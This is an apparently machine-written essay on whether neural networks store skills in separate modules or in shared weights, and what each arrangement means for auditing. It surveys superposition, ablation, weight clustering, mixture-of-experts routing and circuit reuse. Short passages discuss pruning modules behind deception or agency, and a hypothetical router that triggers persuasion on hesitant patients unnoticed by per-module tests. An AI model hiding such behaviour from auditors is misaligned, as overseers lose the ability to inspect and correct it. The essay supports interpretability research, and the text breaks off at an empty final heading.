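# Modular and Distributed Storage of Skills in Neural Networks, and What Separation Does for Auditing

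## What it means to store a skill in one place or in many

A neural network is a computer program built from many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. A network trained on varied examples learns many skills. A skill here is the ability to do one kind of task, measured by the network's score on data for that task.

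Training does not record where a skill is stored in a neural network. The skill may be in a part that an engineer can study, switch off or replace separately, or it may be spread across weights that also serve other skills. The difference matters to anyone auditing the network, which means examining it to find out what it can do, what it tends to do and where its faults are.

### One network, drawn twice

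A small network that has learned to add numbers and spell words might have a layer of twenty units between its inputs and outputs. In one version, ten of these units connect only to the incoming digits and the outgoing sum, and the other ten connect only to the incoming sounds and the outgoing letters. Switching off the first ten makes the network fail at every sum but leaves its spelling intact, and switching off the other ten does the reverse.

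In a distributed version of the same network, every unit is connected to all the inputs and outputs, and training has put each unit to work on both addition and spelling. Switching off any ten units causes errors in both skills, so no choice of ten removes spelling and leaves addition intact. Which sums and words come out wrong depends on the ten chosen. The modular and distributed versions might still earn identical scores on tests of addition and spelling, so an examiner who saw only the answers could not tell them apart.

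Each separate group in the first drawing is a module, a set of weights or units that one can run, switch off or replace as a whole. The second drawing shows a distributed representation, in which a skill or concept uses many units and each unit serves many skills or concepts.

### Where the two ideas come from

Both ideas are older than modern AI. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. A few hours after a disturbance, the temperature is even within each room but differs between rooms, and a few days later it is even throughout the building. In the short run each room behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only in aggregate. The computer scientist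 David Parnas, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), compared two ways to divide a small indexing program. One follows the steps of the processing, and the other has each module hide a design decision from the rest, such as how the program stores lines of text. Changing how the text is stored affects every module under the first division but only one under the second. The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied the term to the mind in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which argued that perceptual systems, such as the one for speech, each handle one class of input and work independently of the others. He allowed that modularity comes in degrees.

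The case for sharing came from research on neural networks. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts using one unit per concept with representing each concept as a pattern over many units. Very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, would still need separate modules, with shared patterns inside each, so that storage is "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Hinton also co-wrote *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991), which addresses a problem with training a single network on different subtasks on different occasions: the subtasks interfere with one another, and learning is slow. The paper proposes a set of small separate networks, called experts, and a gating network that assigns each case to an expert. The mixture of experts in today's language models descends from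 this design and uses a learned router to send each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small subnetworks.

### Why a network would share its units

One unit per concept is easy to read and, for many purposes, wasteful. Hinton and colleagues showed this with a piece of geometry. Suppose that a network must record the position of a point in a space of k dimensions, and that each of its n units switches on whenever the point falls inside that unit's own zone. If the zones are small and do not overlap, one unit is on at a time, and accuracy grows only with the kth root of n. If the zones are large and overlapping, many units are on at once, and the pattern changes each time the moving point crosses the edge of any zone. Larger zones mean more crossings. For zones of radius r the accuracy a follows

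a ∝ n · r^(k−1)

so in a space of six dimensions a doubling of the radius makes the record 32 times as accurate. Each unit tells an observer less, and the combination tells far more.

This gain requires the points to be sparse, because many points together activate nearly every unit and their patterns become hard to tell apart. Neighbouring points must also require similar responses, since they share most of their units. Where these conditions hold, training that rewards only good answers does not push a network to confine each concept to one unit.

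Superposition is a related way to save units, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network registers. For example, two units can store three features. The activity of the two units is a point on a plane, and each feature has an arrow 120 degrees from the other two. A feature's reading is how far the point lies along its arrow. When one feature is active alone at strength 1, its arrow reads 1 and the other two read −½, which a unit that ignores negative totals turns into zero. When two features are active at strength 1, each reads only ½, because each cancels part of the other. So the scheme works for features that are seldom active together, which is the sparseness condition again.

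Each of the two units takes part in at least two features, however the three arrows are rotated. If those features are unrelated concepts, the unit that responds to them is called polysemantic. In a language model, such a unit might become active for legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic units, though some researchers dispute it. Either way, polysemanticity concerns concepts and does not settle how the network stores whole skills, since a module that only handled spelling could still be full of overlapping features.

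### Separate parts and separate jobs

The word "modular" covers two properties that need not go together. Structural modularity concerns wiring: strong connections within groups of units and weak ones between groups. Functional specialisation concerns work, and is the degree to which one module does one job and other modules do not do it. In a recent survey, Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a modular system by its wiring and adds that the modules are typically specialised and largely autonomous. The "typically" carries a good deal of weight. His formal definition for machine learning counts a model f as modular if one can rewrite it as

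f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x))

where x is the input, each m is a module with its own parameters and φ combines what they produce. The second drawing of the adding and spelling network passes this test too. Cut its twenty units into any two groups of ten, and the output is a function of what the two groups contribute. The formula guarantees parts and leaves open what each of them does.

The early mixtures of experts show the gap between wiring and work in a real system. In Jacobs and colleagues' account, earlier versions scored the blended answer of all the experts. Write d for the desired output, oᵢ for the output of expert i and pᵢ for the share that the gating network gives it. The error was then

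E = ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²

Under this rule each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave, and many experts end up working on every case. The new rule scored each expert on the whole answer:

E = Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²

With this training objective, an expert that does better than the weighted average on a case gets more responsibility for it, and the system tends to give each case to one expert. The simulations used a logarithmic variant of the objective, which performed better. The two arrangements can have the same wiring between experts and differ only in the training objective, so separating a network into parts is not enough to make the parts specialise.

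Even with the better rule, the number of experts was a poor guide to the number of jobs. Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures of four or eight experts on a small task, telling four vowels apart in recordings of 75 speakers. In every run, only two or three experts stayed in use. In one run with eight experts, one expert handled one pair of similar vowels and two others divided the remaining pair between them. Dividing the task let the mixtures reach the target error in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks of similar size, but both kinds of network scored 90 per cent on new speakers.

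Modules also differ in whether engineers or training determine the parts and their jobs. An engineer can fix both in advance by training each expert separately on a chosen subtask. In the vowel experiment, the engineers fixed the parts and training found the jobs. Nowlan and Hinton report in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that the way the experts split up a task depends strongly on what information the gating network receives. Training may also produce both the parts and their jobs. Salatiello gives the example of induction heads, components of language models that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. Researchers had to discover these after training.

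Modules that emerge in this way pose a difficulty that Parnas did not face. He pointed out that his two divisions of the indexing program could yield identical running programs, because the division exists in the design documents that programmers use to understand and change the code. A trained network exists only in its running form. Unless an engineer built a boundary into it, an investigator has to propose one and then show that it is more than a convenient way to describe the network.

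### Switching parts off

Researchers usually show where a network stores a skill by ablation, which means switching off a part to see what the network can no longer do. To test whether the part is necessary for the skill, they switch it off, leave the rest running and score the skill. To test whether it is sufficient, they keep the part, switch off everything else except the channels that carry inputs in and answers out, and score the skill again.

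Whether a group of units is sufficient for a skill and whether it is necessary are separate questions. Suppose a network has two groups of units that can each do addition alone. Each group is sufficient but not necessary, so an auditor who switched them off one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was involved in addition. The units that read typed characters, by contrast, are necessary for both addition and spelling but sufficient for neither. Switching them off would sharply lower the addition score even though they aren't specialised for addition, so the auditor must also check that other skills remain intact before concluding that a part is specialised. Setting a unit to zero may also send the rest of the network a signal that never occurred in training, which may cause some of the damage. Investigators therefore sometimes substitute the unit's average activity.

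The same two tests apply to a circuit, the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one task. A circuit need not be a module. In the second drawing, the circuits for spelling and addition might each include all twenty units.

Hinton and colleagues ran an early ablation on a network that linked 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings. It had 30 units for letters, 20 in the middle and 30 for features of meaning. After long training it gave the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. After they removed one middle unit, it failed 140 times in 10,000 tests. Typically it made slightly more errors on several words, and it lost no word entirely. Whether a part is necessary therefore depends on how large a part is removed. The middle layer as a whole was necessary for every word, since the letters had no other route to the meanings, but no single unit in it was necessary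 for any word.

In 83 of the 140 failures, the network produced exactly the meaning of another word. A damaged network can therefore give a clear wrong answer instead of noise or no output, which auditors have to consider when they interpret ablation results. The experiment used single words, so it shows how shared storage behaves on a small scale but does not show whether whole skills behave the same way.

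### What an audit asks of a network

An auditor wants to find a skill, explain it, bound its effects, and correct it. For spelling, finding the skill means learning that the network can spell, even if nobody mentioned spelling, and identifying the parts responsible. Explaining it means describing the steps well enough to predict what the network will do with a word that no test has included. Bounding its effects means determining which other outputs the spelling parts can influence. The interface, meaning the information that one module passes to another, matters here. Correcting the skill means fixing an error, such as a misspelling of "receive", without disrupting the network's arithmetic.

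Sharing weights has its most direct effect when a network is corrected. Hinton and colleagues damaged their word network by adding noise to every connection of the middle units, which cut its score from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. They then retrained it with a few of the words left out. Errors on the missing words also fell substantially, though their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words, because the retraining removed noise from weights shared by all the words. This side effect was welcome, but the same coupling means that a change meant for one word can unintentionally affect others.

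The case for safely checking a network in parts rests on four claims: that the network has separate parts, that each part holds one skill, that an auditor gains from this, and that checking every part is enough to check the system. Each claim can be true while the next is false. The vowel mixtures had eight separate experts but far fewer than eight jobs. In Parnas's conventional division, every module had a single clear task, but a reader still could not understand the output module without knowing something about three others. In Simon's building, an inspector could have correctly certified the temperature of each room an hour after the disturbance and still have been wrong about the building by the end of the week.

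## Why separate storage should make auditing cheaper

An auditor who doesn't look inside a network can only feed it inputs and check the answers. For a tiny model, running every possible input and counting the mistakes can prove how well it performs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses this brute-force method as its baseline, but the method becomes untenable for larger models because the number of inputs grows too fast. The paper's shorter proofs depend on knowing how the model computes its answers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah compares understanding a network to reverse-engineering a program. Programmers understand an operating system by reading its code, which is long but finite, and dividing its memory into variables that make sense one at a time, not by trying every input.

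The case for separate storage applies this remedy to whole skills. It has five premises:

1. The network has modules that an auditor can run or switch off one at a time.
2. The modules match the skills that the auditor cares about.
3. The modules affect one another only weakly.
4. Little that matters is hidden in the parts that all the modules share, such as the router that chooses between them.
5. Each module keeps its role when new kinds of input arrive and when training continues.

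If a network stores its skills in separate modules, an auditor can examine each module on its own, so the work grows with the number of skills instead of the number of ways to combine them.

### Counting the tests

Suppose a network has ten skills and twenty test cases are enough to examine each one. If the skills do not interact, 10 × 20 = 200 tests cover everything. But perhaps any two skills can interact, so that the network misspells a word only when it is also working out a date. There are 45 pairs of skills, and each pair has 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of cases, which adds 18,000 tests. Groups of three would add another 960,000. If all ten skills can interact at once, there are 20¹⁰ combinations, or about 10 trillion. In general, for k skills with n cases each, the number of combinations involving t skills at a time is

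C(k, t) · n^t

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t skills from k.

The same ten modules, each holding exactly one skill, could give any of these totals. An auditor can run fewer tests when it is justified to skip combinations of skills, and that depends on how weakly the skills interact. A network with no visible parts would need just as few tests if its skills never affected one another, but an auditor couldn't know this without running the tests they hoped to skip. Separate parts can provide the evidence without those tests. If no path leads from one module to another, the wiring alone shows that the first cannot affect the second.

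Some statistical models make the same point in their formulas. Upadhya and Cohen (2024), in *NeurCAM*, build on the generalized additive model, which has the form

g(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here each xᵢ is one input, each fᵢ is a learned curve and f₀ is a constant. A person can plot the curves, read a value off each and add them up. With ten inputs, there are ten curves to inspect. Letting pairs of inputs interact adds as many as 45 surfaces, and that maximum grows with the square of the number of inputs. Upadhya and Cohen stop at pairs to keep the model interpretable, and they limit how many pairs it can use.

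Software testers also rely on failures involving only a few interacting factors. The US standards agency NIST found that one or two factors trigger most software failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing* page, nobody has found a failure that needs more than six. Testers can also cover many combinations with one test. If a single input could exercise all ten skills, it would cover 45 pairs at once, so as few as 400 tests might cover all 18,000 pairs. Covering every combination of six skills would still take at least 20⁶, or 64 million, tests. Slides from NASA (2012) call for more empirical work on this pattern, and raise the possibility that larger interactions make up more of the remaining faults once users have found and fixed the simple ones. The pattern also describes programs that people wrote, so it may not hold for networks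 whose units serve many skills.

### Removing a module without understanding it

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a way to use modules without understanding how they work. He notes that neuroscientists have linked skills such as language and memory consolidation to regions of the brain, often without learning how those regions work. If trained networks also develop modules, investigators might find the ones behind unwanted kinds of cognition, such as deception or goal-directed agency, and set their weights to zero, which Ngo calls module pruning. He thinks this is much more achievable than reading a network's specific thoughts, and suspects that very crude monitoring of the network's activity may be enough to identify many modules.

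Removing a large piece would probably also damage wanted skills, so Ngo suggests retraining the network afterwards on smaller and more trustworthy data. His example is offensive text. Developers can't remove all of it from a huge collection of internet pages, but they might remove the units that encode it and then continue training on a cleaner collection. He also considers training a system to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour forms a module that developers can cut out. Anthropic has since built a related method, GRAM, which trains small removable groups of neurons on hazardous subjects such as biology. Participants in a 2022 AI Safety Camp project had a similar motive, and ask in their *Introduction* how to make agents develop their goals as submodules, which would be easier to modify and control.

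Ngo has substantial doubts. He considers the evidence mixed on whether structural modules match functions. Researchers have found circuits with recognisable functions, but also polysemantic units. He claims only that retraining might restore the wanted skills without recreating the unwanted module. He calls the idea of training for misbehaviour highly speculative, and is very uncertain whether advanced systems will have modules that correspond directly to the skills people care about. *LLM Modularity*, an early attempt to separate coding from a language model's other abilities, reported at most about 65 to 75 per cent separability.

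If a module is pruned, auditors don't have to explain it, but they do have to show that no other part can do the same job and that the remaining skills still work. Ngo's definition of a module makes this harder because, unlike Fodor's, it doesn't require a module's information to stay inside the module. A module could therefore be easy to locate and still strongly affect everything around it.

### Where the premises can fail

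There is little reason to expect training to produce separate parts by default. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that modular solutions are a vanishingly small part of all solutions, even when the problem is itself modular, and relies on noise during training to steer networks towards them. One reader of Ngo's proposal pointed out that nearby neurons in a brain can communicate using fewer resources than distant ones, which favours local clusters, whereas a standard network layer often connects every unit to every unit in the next layer with no such difference.

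Modules that an engineer builds in may still not match the skills on an auditor's list. Mixture-of-experts language models have separate experts by construction, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers typically optimise the routing for load balancing (spreading work evenly) rather than for jobs that a person could name. The mismatch may also come from the auditor's list. Deceiving someone takes fluent language, planning and a good guess at what the listener believes, all of which have innocent uses, so a network could have a separate module for each of these skills without having one for deception.

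Shared parts are another place for faults to hide. Salatiello writes a typical modular model as

f(x) = g(r(x))

where r is the router, which picks the active modules, and g combines their outputs. Every skill depends on both. If the router can switch each of ten modules on or off, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, and testing the modules one at a time covers ten of them. Suppose that a medical module and a persuasion module each pass every test, but the router activates them together whenever a patient hesitates over an expensive treatment. The fault lies in the router, so an auditor who only tested the modules would miss it. In ordinary language models, the author of *LLM Modularity* suspects that attention heads, the components that move information between words, are less tied to particular tasks than other layers. If so, a good deal of the machinery is shared.

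A module's role can also change after the audit. A router may send an unfamiliar input to an expert that auditors never tested on similar inputs, and further training can revive a skill that seemed to be gone. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on two families of logic tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover performance on one family. A little more training often brought back some performance on the other. How entangled the two families were depended heavily on the initial random weights, so a map of one network's modules might be wrong for another network with the same design and data.

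### The case for sharing

The opposing view is that shared storage is often the better design, and that requiring separate parts for auditing would make the network worse. One argument for this view is that sharing gives a network more capacity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition mainly as a way to store features. Later work extended it to computation, including *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), which gives a construction in which one layer computes many more new features than it has neurons.

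In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) study how few neurons a network needs when its features share them. Their main task is to compute m yes-or-no features at once, each of which is true when two particular input features are both true. With a separate neuron for each output, the network needs m neurons. With shared neurons it needs roughly √m, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a million features take on the order of a thousand neurons. Adler and Shavit prove that no design can do much better. The result again depends on sparse features, and the size of the network they construct more than doubles with each further feature that can be active at once. If whole skills follow the same pattern, a network saves the most neurons by mixing skills that rarely occur together, which are the skills an auditor would like to treat as unrelated.

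The same bound gives a rough estimate of how much wider a layer must be to keep skills separate. A layer of n neurons can compute at most about n² features, again ignoring logarithms. If an engineer splits it into ten groups of n/10 neurons, with no connections between groups, each group can compute at most about n²/100 features, for a total of n²/10. Getting back to n² takes √10 times as many neurons, or about 3.2 times. The wider layer has the same number of weights as the original because its groups aren't connected to each other. This estimate assumes that the skills have no features in common.

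Overlap also improves performance at a given width, at least in simple models. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained small networks to reproduce lists of features after squeezing them through a layer with far fewer dimensions. Without overlap, a layer of width w stores only the w most frequent features, and the error depends on how often the ignored ones occur. With strong overlap the network represents every feature, and the error comes from interference. For v arrows of length 1 in w dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

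√((v − w) / (w(v − 1)))

Three evenly spaced arrows on a plane have an overlap of ½, which is the interference in the earlier example of two units storing three features. When the number of features v is much larger than the width w, the overlap approaches 1/√w and its square approaches 1/w, so doubling the width roughly halves the error. The versions with overlapping features had lower error, and Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models. Modules can still use superposition internally, but the result shows that requiring one unit per concept would increase error.

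Learning one skill can also help a network learn another, which affects the estimate of what is lost by separating skills, since that estimate assumed they had nothing in common. In another experiment by Michaud and colleagues, each of four basic tasks was to determine whether the number of ones among four particular digits was odd or even. A combined task was to do the same for all sixteen digits. Of 40 networks trained on the combined task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. When the training data also included the basic tasks, 27 of 40 did, probably because the network works out the four small answers first and then combines them. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that a self-driving car does not need to be trained on a broad collection of text.

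Reuse of this kind does not necessarily prevent auditing. If the combined skill used a clear output from each of four modules, an auditor could check each output where it was passed on. Auditing is harder when the network builds on shared results without keeping them in identifiable places. When Michaud and colleagues pruned a language model to specialise it in Python code, removing neurons at random worked about as well, after some retraining, as removing those scored as least relevant to Python.

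Skills that share units may still be separable in other coordinates. Suppose one skill depends on the sum of two units' activity and another on the difference. Both skills use both units, but the sum and the difference can vary independently, so an engineer who used them as coordinates could remove one skill and keep the other. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such coordinates in networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. For two of the tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger, they measured separation with an index that is higher when removing each task's part harms that task and spares the other. In one type of network, the index was 0.00 when they divided the units between the tasks, 0.37 when they rotated the coordinates first, and 0.47 when they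 used a more flexible linear change of coordinates.

This weakens the case for building separate parts, since a network that looks thoroughly mixed may already have a cleaner description. Olah thinks we can understand a network only by breaking its activity into understandable features, and that modularity may then make the network easier to understand. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but he is terrified by the thought of a program whose memory has no coherent variables.

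Using other coordinates doesn't remove the problem of shared parts, however. Saha and colleagues found that information relevant to the two tasks could also lie outside the tasks' own coordinates. They learned the coordinates from trials of tasks they had already chosen, but an auditor looking for a skill that nobody has mentioned would have no such trials.

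## How separately ordinary networks store their skills

An auditor who has no trials of a skill can still look for groups in a network's weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) did this for image classifiers in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, to find out how structurally modular networks are after ordinary training. They also tried training networks to form groups, but most of their measurements come from networks that were not trained to do so.

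### Clusters in the weights

The method turns a network into a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a unit. Each line joins two units in neighbouring layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each point is instead the output of a whole filter.

The next step is to score a division of the points into k groups, X₁ to X_k:

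n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the lines that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the weight of all lines at each point, summed over the group's points. Each term is the share of a group's connection weight that leads outside the group. If two groups each have a volume of 10 and the lines between them have a total weight of 1, each term is 0.1 and the n-cut is 0.2. A lower n-cut means the groups are more separate, and dividing it by k gives the average share per group.

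Trying every division would take too long, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It starts from the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A contains the weight between each pair of units and D contains each unit's total weight. The first k eigenvectors of this matrix give every unit k coordinates, and units that are strongly connected to each other tend to get similar coordinates. A standard algorithm then gathers units with nearby coordinates into k groups. Most of the experiments used 12 groups.

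Any network with a few large weights and many tiny ones will show some clustering by accident. As a final control, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled copy, and repeated this 50 times. If a trained network scores lower than all 50 copies, its groups come from how training arranged the weights and not just from the mix of weight sizes.

The simplest networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and learned to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. Filan and colleagues trained some with no extra measures and some with dropout, which switches off random units during training. All 20 of these networks beat every shuffle, both before and after pruning, which removed 90 per cent of the weights. Results for other networks were much less consistent, as a selection shows:

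| Network | n-cut after training | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, digits, dropout and pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional (VGG), photographs, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
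| Larger convolutional (VGG), photographs, dropout and pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

After pruning, none of the 40 small convolutional networks had a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions. Six larger networks, trained by other researchers on a big collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions, but only about 1 to 7 per cent lower than the shuffled average.

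Even in the clearest positive results, the networks are far from separable. In the fully connected networks, about 86 per cent of connection weight crossed between the 12 groups before training. After training on digits with dropout and pruning, 70 per cent did, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled copies. An auditor who studied one of these groups alone would ignore most of its connections. Pruning may also count as a mild pressure towards modules, since Filan and colleagues chose it partly because a penalty on connections plausibly made brains modular. Before pruning, the fully connected networks' scores were only 1 to 4 per cent below those of their shuffled copies. When the researchers divided the networks into two groups instead of 12, no network did significantly better than chance.

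The clusters seem to come from learning. Networks trained on random images they could not learn to label were no more clusterable than their shuffles, while networks that managed to memorise a smaller random set usually were. It is less clear that the clusters correspond to jobs. In one test, each picture held two digits side by side and the network had to add them, so separate groups could have handled the two halves. Those networks beat their shuffles more reliably than networks shown two digits of the same class, which fits the idea. But networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either alone, whereas Filan and colleagues had expected lower n-cuts if different regions specialised in different kinds of input.

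### Clusters in the activity

A graph of weights leaves out what happens when the network runs, so a strong connection from a unit that never activates counts as much as one in constant use. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) instead grouped units by what they do, because they considered structural modules useful only if they support distinct functions.

They first measured how similar each pair of units in a layer was. "Upstream" measures compare how the units respond to inputs, for example whether their activity varies together from one image to the next. "Downstream" measures compare the units' effects, such as whether a small change in either would move the network's outputs in the same way. An algorithm then searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score, which one can write as

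Q = Σ (e_c − a_c²)

where e_c is the share of all the similarity that lies between pairs inside group c, a_c is the share that involves the group's units, and a_c² is what chance would put inside the group. If two equal groups contain 80 per cent of the similarity between them, Q = 0.8 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.3.

In simple fully connected networks, the upstream measures usually produced similar groups, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones. For example, two units might both respond to a closed loop in a handwritten digit, but one raises the score for 8 while the other lowers the score for 1. Upstream measures would group these units together because of their shared response, while downstream measures would separate them because their effects differ. An auditor would need the upstream grouping to learn what triggers a skill and the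 downstream grouping to bound its effects.

Modularity measured from weights can differ from modularity measured from activity for similar reasons. Lange and colleagues cite earlier evidence that groups can share information even when the connections between them are extremely sparse. They add that distinct functions often need to share information. For example, knowing what an object is helps to find where it is. Dropout raised modularity dramatically in their networks, as it often did in the weight graphs, so a routine training choice can change how modular a network looks by either method.

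### Task masks, shared circuits and edits

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber started with known tasks and looked for the weights behind each one, whereas clustering finds groups first and leaves open what each group does. They froze a trained network and learned a mask for each task, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. They trained each mask to perform its task well with few weights. Comparing the masks for two tasks shows how many weights the tasks share.

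Their networks often used different weights for different functions, but they also failed to reuse weights where it would have made sense. A network that had to add two pairs of numbers, for instance, tended to learn the same operation twice. An auditor who corrected addition for the first pair could then leave the error in place for the second. Results from masks need careful interpretation because learning a mask is a form of training. Other researchers have found masks that make an untrained, random network perform well above chance, so finding a mask shows that some subset of the weights can do a task, but not that the full network does it that way.

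*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in a version of GPT-2. One was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The other was to read a list of coloured objects and give the colour of one of them. About 78 per cent of the attention heads in the circuits for the two tasks were the same, although the tasks look unrelated. Adjusting four heads so that the colour circuit behaved more like the name circuit raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. Understanding one circuit therefore helped to repair the other, but the overlap would also make it hard to remove either skill alone.

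Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a network helps engineers choose where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* they used causal tracing, which scrambles the input, restores the network's original activity at one place, and checks whether the correct answer returns. If it does, that place carries information about the fact. They then edited the weights in different layers to make the model give a new answer. Edits worked well in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did. One explanation is that a fact passes through many layers, so an edit at any of several layers can override it. In that case, an auditor who has found where a skill is active may still not know where to correct it.

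### Many skills in one language model

Those experiments covered a handful of tasks in models that are small by today's standards. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) tried to map many skills at once. They used Llama 2 and two related models, each with about 7 billion weights. All three date from 2023, so the results describe an older generation of language model. Each module was a single weight matrix, and each layer has seven of them.

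Bhandari and colleagues collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT 3.5 label which cognitive skills each question needs, such as working memory or planning. For each set of questions, they pruned the weights that mattered least to the model's answers and recorded how much of every matrix survived. Multiplying the two tables links skills to matrices:

strength of link between skill i and module k = Σⱼ (count of skill i in dataset j) × (importance of module k for dataset j)

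They then connected skills that rely on the same matrices and used a standard algorithm to find communities among them. If the models were organised as psychologists organise the mind, the communities would match categories such as memory, language and social cognition. Their measure of agreement is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. It stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models at every level of pruning.

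The matrices also formed communities, each with a distinct mix of skills. To test whether these mixes mattered, Bhandari and colleagues trained the models further on sets of questions, changing only the matrices in the matching community. This changed those weights more than any other arrangement did, but it gave no clear gain in accuracy over training an equally large random selection of matrices. Training all the matrices worked best. Michaud and colleagues similarly found that random pruning did about as well as targeted pruning for Python code.

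This is evidence against a neat match between human skill categories and individual matrices, and weaker evidence against separate storage in general. A single matrix has millions of weights and could contain several separate mechanisms. The model might also divide its work into categories that psychologists have not named. And the method can link two skills because the same questions require both, even if the model handles them separately. ChatGPT's labels therefore affect which links the method finds, as well as what the skills are called.

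### One picture from two networks

A network might share its parts in an orderly way, as a well-written program reuses one function, or in a disorderly way. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends towards disorder, which they call a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces that it uses in different contexts, and entangled because those pieces also influence behaviour that should be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity has one mechanism and independent abilities stay separate. Because of fracture, an auditor who removed one copy of addition would leave others in place, and because of entanglement, the removal would also damage something else.

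Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Recording one unit's activity at every position also produces a picture, which shows what that unit contributes.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Visitors had no set target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing its calculations. They then made a second network with the same layers but random weights, and trained it with gradient descent, the standard training method, until it drew the same skull.

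The two networks produced effectively identical pictures of a skull, but their internal units were very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and distinct units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patches, and the two sides of the skull did not match until the final layer. Changing some single weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or closed one eye, while changing single weights in the trained network distorted the whole skull.

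Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network would look orderly in other coordinates, as the networks of Saha and colleagues did. They tried an alternative set of coordinates and also changed many weights together in random directions. The trained network still lost its symmetry, and the evolved one still varied in sensible ways. They suspect the order of learning explains the difference, because the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls.

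A harder objection is that the trained network only had to reproduce one picture, so nothing rewarded it for finding a rule that covers both sides. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, or might just produce more fracture with fewer errors. They also do not claim that gradient descent always leads to fracture.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence for language models consists mostly of uneven behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025 GPT-4o could replace chosen items in a list of numbers but not chosen words in a sentence, and it could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues call such cases suggestive. Inconsistent answers can have other causes.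 By their own account, a model can also be fractured and still answer consistently, as their trained network was when it drew the skull perfectly.

The evidence from inside a language model is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which describes how Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly through a rule of thumb about numbers near 40 and 50. They take this as a sign that the model lacks a single proper method. But the paper also reports that the same addition circuitry was at work in very different contexts, and fracture would prevent that kind of reuse. If a model uses one method everywhere, even a rough one, an auditor would only have to find it once.

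### What unified storage changes

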